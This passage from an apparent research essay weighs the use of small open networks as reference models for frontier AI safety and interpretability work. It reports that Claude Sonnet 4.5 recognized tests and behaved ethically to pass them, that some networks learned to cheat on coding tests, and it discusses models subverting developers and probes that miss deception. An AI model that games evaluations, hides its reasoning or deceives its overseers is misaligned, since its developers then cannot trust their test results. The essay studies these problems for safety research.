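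By the survey's own account, the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and running all the tests may take too many resources in large studies. Careful explanations can also be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a class of problems that includes modular addition. A second team proposed a different explanation in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both left something out.

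All five tests concern the network under study. A finding can pass them and still not hold in another network, so the group needs separate evidence for its claim about other systems.

### Where is the claim likeliest to break?

Studies that are too weak to settle a question can still add to the list of differences, because a reason for suspicion is enough to list one. Venkatesh and Usama and Chang give a good reason to include more than one attention design in the group, although they did not establish that the design affects which findings carry over.

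| Difference | How it could break the claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | The probe may detect the layout of a test instead of its purpose | Rewrite tests to look like ordinary requests |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning may change how a system represents tests | Compare Olmo 3 before and after that stage |
| Attention and experts | The network may store the signal in a form that the probe can't read | Include a network with linear attention and a mixture of experts |
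| Length of task | A signal in the opening prompt may fade during hours of work | Apply the probe at every step of a long task |

Format is the most likely problem, because Nayan and colleagues found that several networks recognized tests mainly by their format. The group therefore checks it first. When the prompts have matching formats, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.74, so much of the original signal came from layout, but the claim still holds.

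If the group had instead repeated the original experiment on five siblings of Olmo, it would probably have got about 0.88 each time. The claim would have looked stronger even though nobody had tested its main weakness.

### Twelve passes out of twelve

The group next tries the recipe on twelve open-weight networks, and all twelve score above 0.70. This sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it isn't.

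Suppose that the recipe fails in a proportion *p* of all such networks and that the twelve are an independent random sample. The chance of twelve passes is then (1 − *p*)^12. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Lowering that bound to 5% would require 59 independent networks with no failures.

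The twelve are not independent, either. They come from four families of three, and networks in a family usually share much of their data and training recipe, so if one passes, the others probably will too. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of networks, *m* is the number in each family, and *r* is the correlation between results within a family. If *r* is 0.8, the effective number of networks is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 4.6. Replacing 12 with 4.6 in the first formula raises the bound to about 48%.

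Testing more networks from the same families barely lowers the bound. With six from each family instead of three, the group would have 24 networks but an effective number of only 4.8, and the bound would be 46%. Adding eight networks, each from a new family, would lower it to about 21%.

These figures are approximate. The group can't estimate *r* from its own results, because twelve passes contain no variation, so it has to take a value from findings that held in some networks and failed in others. If *r* were 0.3, the bound would be about 33%. But the calculation treats the four families as independent, although developers copy each other's designs and train on each other's outputs, so the true bound could be higher than 48%.

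### From open networks to a more capable system

Even a much lower bound would apply only to networks from the population that the group sampled. Trott points out that nobody has clear principles for what makes a sample of language models representative, so researchers find it hard to say which population they are studying. In the illustration, the population is roughly the open-weight chat assistants that the group could run. A more capable closed system is outside that population, so the group needs a further reason to apply the bound to it.

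One possible reason to think a finding applies to a frontier system is a trend across smaller networks. If a result changes smoothly as networks grow, researchers can extend the curve to a larger one. This works well for some quantities, such as pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a network predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to be honest and harmless, among other things, so a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting how a system will respond to safety tests.

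The power law relating test recognition to model size in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* did not hold up. It predicted a stronger signal in the larger Gemma 2 networks, but Manek found a weaker one.

In two checks, Manek also found no evidence that memorization explained the irregular results. Qwen, which the original study had excluded, was therefore probably a real exception, and leaving it out made the trend look more general than it was.

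The other possible reason is a mechanism that the larger system should share. Trott suggests that induction heads carry over well partly because they find earlier repetitions, which directly helps a network with its training task of predicting the next token. Researchers also defined these heads in terms of tokens, without relying on abstract human ideas.

"This is a safety test" is an abstract human concept, and recognizing safety tests helps a model predict only a small part of its training text. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the incentive to recognize them, as it seems to have done with o3. But that doesn't explain why the model's internal representation of being tested should stay in a form that a simple probe can read.

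Since neither argument is strong, the group should make a risky prediction. It chooses Kimi K3, which is far larger than any of the twelve and which nobody in the group has examined. Before loading the weights, it publishes three predictions:

- The recipe will produce a probe that scores between 0.70 and 0.80.
- The best layer will be in the first third of the network.
- Removing the probe's direction will shrink the gap in refusals by at least a fifth.

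It also commits to choosing the layer with one set of prompts and scoring the probe on another, because Kimi K3 has 93 layers and the best of 93 scores is likely to be high partly by luck.

The probe scores 0.74, but the best layer is halfway through the network, and removing the direction leaves the gap in refusals unchanged. The group reports all three results. Being wrong about the layer does little harm, because the recipe searches every layer anyway. The unchanged gap is more serious. Kimi K3 evidently carries information about whether a prompt is a test, but its refusals don't seem to depend on the part that the probe reads. If the group had published only the score, the company would probably have assumed that the refusals depend on that part.

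### Who can check the closed system?

A developer can escape the extrapolator's circle by training the probe on its own system and checking the result. The small network is still useful to the developer because the group has already found that format can inflate the probe's score and that a good score may be unrelated to refusals.

A probe can also be moved between models, but only with the same access. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports experiments with maps learned between the activations of open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A direction mapped from one model to another could steer or read the second model about as well as that model's own direction, if the texts used to learn the map covered the relevant subject. A map learned from one kind of text was much less useful for a tool that reads another kind.

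The researchers did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. They point out that anyone who can record the second model's activations could find the direction there without a map.

Outsiders arguing a claim about a frontier system need either access to the system or a prediction about its behaviour. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* says that both internal and outside evaluators should get access to activations where appropriate. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and find none, or if the model is similar enough to one that has already passed.

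Outside evaluators may soon get more access. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving them employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, wants these evaluators to try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

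Without access, the group can still predict what the closed system will do, for instance that it will refuse more harmful requests in obvious tests than in the same tests rewritten as ordinary requests. Anyone with an account can check this. A correct prediction would not show that the probe would work, because the system might respond to the format through some other mechanism. But if the rewriting made no difference, the company would have less reason to worry that recognition distorts its refusal tests.

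### Stand-ins in safety cases

Developers increasingly have to put such arguments in writing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

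OpenAI has already used smaller training runs as evidence about a larger one. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI is in a stronger position than the fictional group because it can look inside both the smaller and the larger model and knows how their training differs. But a smaller run can miss failures that appear only in a more capable system. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a model that could keep working on a problem for a long time. In limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company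 paused access to it.

A safety case can also compare a new system with an older one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says the developer then has to show that the comparison is fair, for example that differences in data don't bias it.

The EU code has detailed rules for such comparisons. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

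- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference, for instance in architecture or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well and leave a wide margin for uncertainty. If the model later loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or assess the newer model in full.

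*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can rely on that result for Sonnet, provided Sonnet has similar safeguards. The rule lets a developer apply a safety finding for a more capable model to a less capable one, but a small open network could not serve as the reference for a frontier system, because the frontier system would score higher.

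Even the permitted comparison, between a model and its predecessor, depends on the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling the newer model safer means only that it did better on tests that somebody built.

Barez and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Their proxies are sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers train to imitate the activations of a particular model. A proxy may produce the same output as the original by different steps, so the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy.

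The survey suggests testing a proxy with interchange interventions. Researchers record the activity that one input produces in a network and insert it while the same network processes another input. They do this in both the proxy and the original, then check whether the two networks' outputs change in the same way.

Barez and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to small open networks that stand in for frontier systems, though they are not writing about these. A sparse autoencoder at least learns from the activations of the model it represents, whereas nobody trained Olmo to match the internals of the company's system.

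A reference network can still support parts of a safety case. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about attempts by a model to subvert its developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
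- The company would detect reasoning about subversion.

All four claims are about the developer's own system, so evidence from another network can't establish any of them. But researchers could use planted-trait networks to find out whether a detector misses this kind of reasoning, and a developer should know about such misses before making the last claim.

### How much evidence does each use need?

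| Use | Evidence needed | What the group can tell the company |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | A sound result in one network | The system may carry a signal that separates tests from ordinary use |
| Choosing methods | Tests in varied networks, including where a break is likely, with all failures reported | Try this recipe, match the formats and search every layer |
| Giving assurance | Tests in the system itself, along with independent evidence of other kinds | Nothing yet |

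A single small network is often enough to form a hypothesis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls results from small models "possibility proofs" because if a small model can do something, a larger one should be able to do it too. This inference is reasonable for abilities but less convincing for habits, since a larger model may be able to do something and seldom do it. It also doesn't work in reverse, because a larger network may have abilities that a small one lacks.

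Choosing a method takes more evidence, because a poor choice can waste months of work on a large system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends testing safety methods on simplified AI systems first, much as medical researchers test treatments on mice with induced diseases. Researchers should compare each method with a simple alternative, and do so on varied systems, because the ranking of tools in AuditBench changed with how the networks had been trained.

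Assurance needs the most support, because people may be harmed if it is wrong. Suppose the company trains the probe on its own system and the probe scores about 0.74, as in Kimi K3. Suppose too that the probe is equally good at separating the tests the system recognizes from those it doesn't, though nobody has shown this. It might then flag 60% of the recognized tests and 25% of the others.

If the system recognizes 500 of 1,000 tests as tests, the probe misses 200 of those and correctly leaves 375 of the other 500 unflagged. The system therefore recognized about 35% of the 575 unflagged tests. The company could reasonably use the flags to decide which tests to rewrite first, but it shouldn't assume that the system took the unflagged tests for ordinary use.

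## One reference network, several, or none?

The fictional group needed a network it knew well, twelve others to test its recipe on, and a very large one for a risky prediction. Few real groups can do all of that alone, so each depends on which networks other people study. Some researchers want the field to concentrate on one network. Others would choose a network to suit each question, and a growing number prefer to work directly on the most capable systems they can access.

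### The case for one network

Sharkey et al. favour shared references because researchers can check their results against each other and accumulate tools. For example, other groups could correct the original account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small because they had the same weights and could run the same sentences. If each group had used its own network, a disagreement might have meant only that the networks differed.

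Leo Gao of OpenAI made a related argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao wants researchers to understand a small network fully before they move to larger ones, but doesn't ask them all to use the same one. An interpretable GPT-1, for instance, would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and Gao thinks a method is more likely to keep working on them if researchers know why it works. Researchers are still far from full understanding, since every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise.

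One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in their head. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Another commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer networks, and then move to two layers and then four.

*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* defends small networks by comparing them to Mendel's peas. But Mendel went on to study hawkweed, which often makes seeds without fertilization, and couldn't reproduce the ratios he had found in peas. Researchers who concentrate on one network likewise risk finding patterns that don't hold in others. If Cammarata is right that InceptionV1's last layer is faulty, researchers might have found the fault much sooner by studying a second network as closely.

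### Krogh's principle

The Danish physiologist August Krogh gave the classic argument for choosing a different animal for each problem. In a 1929 lecture, he said that for many problems, one animal or a few are the most convenient to study. Krogh had earlier studied breathing with Christian Bohr, who used a tortoise whose windpipe divides unusually high in the neck. This let them measure each lung separately.

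The best-known case is the squid's giant nerve fibre, or axon, which Hodgkin and Huxley studied. The zoologist John Z. Young described it in the 1930s, and *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann's patch electrode* reports that he found transparent tubes up to a millimetre wide, each formed from several hundred small neurons. Mammalian axons are less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, according to *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology*. The squid's axon is wide enough that experimenters could put more than one electrode inside it and replace the salts in its fluid.

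Hodgkin and Huxley began measuring the currents across the membrane of the squid's axon at Plymouth in the summer of 1947, according to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*. The squid was useful because its axon was unusually large, but the mechanism they found in it turned out to be widespread.

Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization*, call such animals Krogh organisms and distinguish them from model organisms. Biologists expect a model organism to represent many species and to help with many problems, so they standardize it and build databases around it. They choose a Krogh organism for one feature and seldom build much infrastructure around it. What they learn from it may hold widely or only in that species, and they find out by comparing it with other species.

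Some Krogh organisms are useful because they lack a problem that humans have. Naked mole rats rarely get cancer, so biologists study what protects them. Green and colleagues call such organisms negative models. The networks that Yudelson and Ivanov trained could serve as negative models for misalignment, because they learned to cheat on coding tests without becoming noticeably worse in other ways. Researchers could ask why the cheating didn't spread to other behavior.

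A panel of networks chosen on Krogh's principle would suit interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides into six orientations with different goals. Researchers who study how networks learn need training checkpoints, while those who test safety tools need a network that behaves like a current product, and no candidate is best for both.

### Has biology's list become too short?

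Many biologists think their field has neglected Krogh's advice. In Quanta Magazine's *Biology's Search for New Model Organisms* (2016), Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado of the Stowers Institute complained that a handful of species is very unlikely to cover the range of what living things do. The article cites roughly seven standard animals, out of an estimated 9 million species.

*Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions* (Gallant, 2025) gives an example of what a short list can miss. Diabetes researchers studied the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar stable through long fasts, and found a compound that doctors now use to treat type 2 diabetes.

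Publication data support the complaint in some fields. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, counted American papers on insect neuroscience and behaviour. The fruit fly's share rose from 65% in 1997 (53 papers, against 28 on all other insects) to 87% in 2017 (106 against 16). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, articles in the journal *Genetics* on species outside the official list made up a quarter of the total in 2010 but three quarters of the diversity.

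Across biomedicine as a whole, however, Peirson (2017) reports in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* that the diversity of species studied has grown since 1975, though more slowly in the 1990s. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017) notes that NIH-funded research may cover a considerably narrower range of species than other research. In developmental biology, *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* found that the popularity of species declines smoothly, with no gap between "model organisms" and the others.

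Farris also found that researchers had begun to abandon other species before American funders did. New genetic tools worked in only a few animals, so researchers switched to those animals. The same could easily happen with networks. A student who needs a feature dictionary this month will choose a network that has one, whether or not that network suits the question.

The complaint applies only partly to AI. A short list of species may be enough if the aim is human medicine, and safety researchers likewise care mainly about a few frontier systems. Their reference networks need to differ in the ways frontier systems differ from each other, such as in attention design and later training, but they don't need to represent every network ever trained.

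A panel also divides people's effort, which is the best argument against it. But switching between networks is easier than switching between organisms. Much interpretability software works on many networks, whereas a fly laboratory can't switch to zebrafish by changing a line of code. Dictionaries and detailed circuit diagrams still take a lot of work for each network, so a panel of perhaps four or five networks makes more sense than one of forty.

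### Going straight to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team proposed judging methods by whether they solve safety-relevant tasks on modern models.

Its main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model was recognizing the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When the researchers subtracted a steering direction for test recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

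Similarly, a Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately now thinks it learned little from the reconstruction scores. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

The Sonnet result is impressive, and nobody could have got it from GPT-2 small, which doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test. But the team acknowledges that it is hard to show that an intervention removed test recognition rather than simply having side effects. The steering itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour counted in the 8%.

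Critics worry more about what happens once doing well on a task becomes the goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without writing this. Google DeepMind gives this example and advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the general approach but objects that the team never explains how anyone would notice that a task no longer reflected the real aim. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that chasing scores will crowd out understanding.

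A well-understood reference network could help with that problem, because researchers can use it to check whether a tool succeeds for the right reason. Direct study also leaves most people out, since outsiders can't repeat the Sonnet experiment, and Anthropic has since replaced the model several times. The Google DeepMind team still sees a use for stand-ins. Its suggested tasks include finding the hidden goal of a planted-trait network, and it treats Sonnet 4.5 as a stand-in for more capable systems that don't exist yet.

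### Six candidates

The table rates six open networks. It includes Olmo 3 instead of Ai2's newest release, Olmicro, because Ai2 has published each stage of Olmo 3's training as an assistant.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Olmo 3 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 35B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost (size of weights) | Good: 0.25 GB | Good: up to 24 GB | Good to fair: 14 or 64 GB | Fair: 62 GB | Fair: 70 GB | Poor: 5,600 GB |
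| Open data | Poor: text unpublished | Good: text in exact order | Good: text and code | Poor: text unpublished | Poor: text unpublished | Poor: text unpublished |
| Seeds and checkpoints | Fair: five Stanford copies | Good: 154 checkpoints, ten runs at some sizes | Fair: all checkpoints, but costly to rerun | Poor: finished versions | Poor: finished versions | Poor: finished versions |
| Dictionaries | Good: several sets | Fair: some sizes | Poor: no set like Gemma Scope | Poor: one layer | Good: every layer, mostly for base versions | Poor: no set like Gemma Scope |
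| Modern architecture | Poor: 2019 design | Poor: older attention | Fair: no experts | Fair: no experts | Good: mixture of experts | Good: mostly linear attention |
| Reasoning and agent training | Poor: none | Poor: none | Fair: reasoning stages public | Good, but recipe unpublished | Good, but recipe unpublished | Good, but recipe unpublished |
| Safety-relevant behaviour | Poor: no training to refuse | Poor: no training to refuse | Good: known to learn cheating | Fair: refuses, but less studied | Fair: related networks recognize tests | Fair: very capable, but less studied |

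The sizes are based on 2 bytes per weight. Kimi K3's weights alone would then fill 70 H100s, which would cost $140 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the number of chips to 18. A shared service such as NDIF is the obvious way for universities to use a network of this size.

An older network in a series is sometimes better to study than the newest one. For example, Google's dictionaries cover all of Gemma 3, so for many purposes it is a much better reference than Gemma 4.

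Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because the rows that matter depend on the question.

### Matching a network to a question

**How does a mechanism form during training?** Pythia is the best choice if the mechanism is simple enough for it to learn. Its ten sibling runs each trained on the text in a different order, so if the mechanism forms at about the same step in all of them, no single passage can have triggered it. Researchers should then repeat the main experiment on Olmicro. If the mechanism appears only in reasoning models, they should use Olmo 3.

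**Does a monitoring method work at larger scale?** Testing this requires several sizes of one network, so Gemma 3 is better than any single candidate in the table. Its largest version has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. Researchers could measure how often a monitor misses something at each size, publish a prediction for Kimi K3, which is about 100 times larger than the largest Gemma 3, and then test it. If the prediction fails, the cause could be Kimi K3's different design, its size or both. A company that wants to use the monitor would need to know about the failure in any case.

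Olmo 3's Think version is the best place to start studying how a reasoning model represents being tested, because researchers can search its training text for documents about AI evaluations and compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They should first check that the model recognizes tests and not just their format, and allow for habits it may have picked up from DeepSeek or Qwen. They could then study a Qwen reasoning model, and after that a closed system if its developer agrees.

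### Rules for adopting and retiring a network

Nobody decides which networks are references. NIH's list shows that an official body can give a species that kind of status, but a list for AI would go out of date much faster, so it would need rules for removing networks as well as adding them.

Wang and colleagues already propose entry tests for planted-trait networks. A network should show the trait reliably, stay about as capable as the original, and have no obvious unnatural signs in its writing or activations. They also compared what earlier projects had measured. Of these measures, AuditBench's predecessor on hidden objectives and *The Model Organism Lottery* had reported only how often the trait appeared.

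An ordinary network needs different tests. Before adopting one, a community could ask for:

- a licence that lets anyone keep and share copies, with a hash for each file
- a written statement of the questions the network is meant for
- two independent groups that have reproduced a few standard findings on it, such as induction heads
- a host that has promised to keep the files available for several years.

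When a reference network is replaced, the old and new networks should overlap for a period. Suppose a committee reviews the panel once a year and wants to replace an old network. It could pick the ten findings that other papers rely on most, pay someone to repeat them on the new network, and publish the results, including the failures. The new network would then start with a small literature of its own, and researchers would learn which of the ten findings had been specific to the old network.

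The committee should retire a reference network one question at a time. Pythia, for example, can't support work on agents but is still a good reference for studying how circuits form. The committee should stop recommending a network for a question when it can't show the behaviour being studied, or when findings from the network repeatedly fail to hold in newer ones. The network's files should stay online so that people can check old papers.

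Counting papers would be a poor way to decide. The number of papers on fission yeast has held steady at about 500 a year, but *Model organism databases* reports that each paper now contains much more information than it used to. Research on a mature reference network could likewise look stagnant if its papers grew richer but not more numerous. The committee also shouldn't consist only of people whose careers depend on the current panel. Gallant sees this problem in American biology, where researchers who work on the standard species dominate the committees that award grants.

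### Who would pay?

Storing the weights of a small network costs very little. Training Olmicro's largest network nine more times, each with a different seed, would cost about $390,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, less than a fifth of the annual value of FlyBase's main grant. Nine more runs of Olmo 3 32B would cost about $25 million.

Public funders could reasonably pay for hosting, the shared service and sibling runs of small networks. These help everybody, and no company has much reason to provide them. Companies are better placed to make dictionaries for large networks, since few others have enough computing power, and they benefit directly when outsiders find faults in their methods. Gallant suggests similar partnerships between agencies, universities and industry for new species, along with software that works for any organism. The AI equivalent would be to fund tools that work on any network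 before funding more material for a particular one.

User fees could cover part of the upkeep, as they do for the *Arabidopsis* database, but they would be hardest on the independent researchers a shared network is supposed to help. Depending on one sponsor is also risky, as FlyBase's staff discovered. An agreement between two or three funders, with copies of the files in more than one country, would cost little extra and would protect the exact weights and training records behind the published results, which nobody could rebuild.
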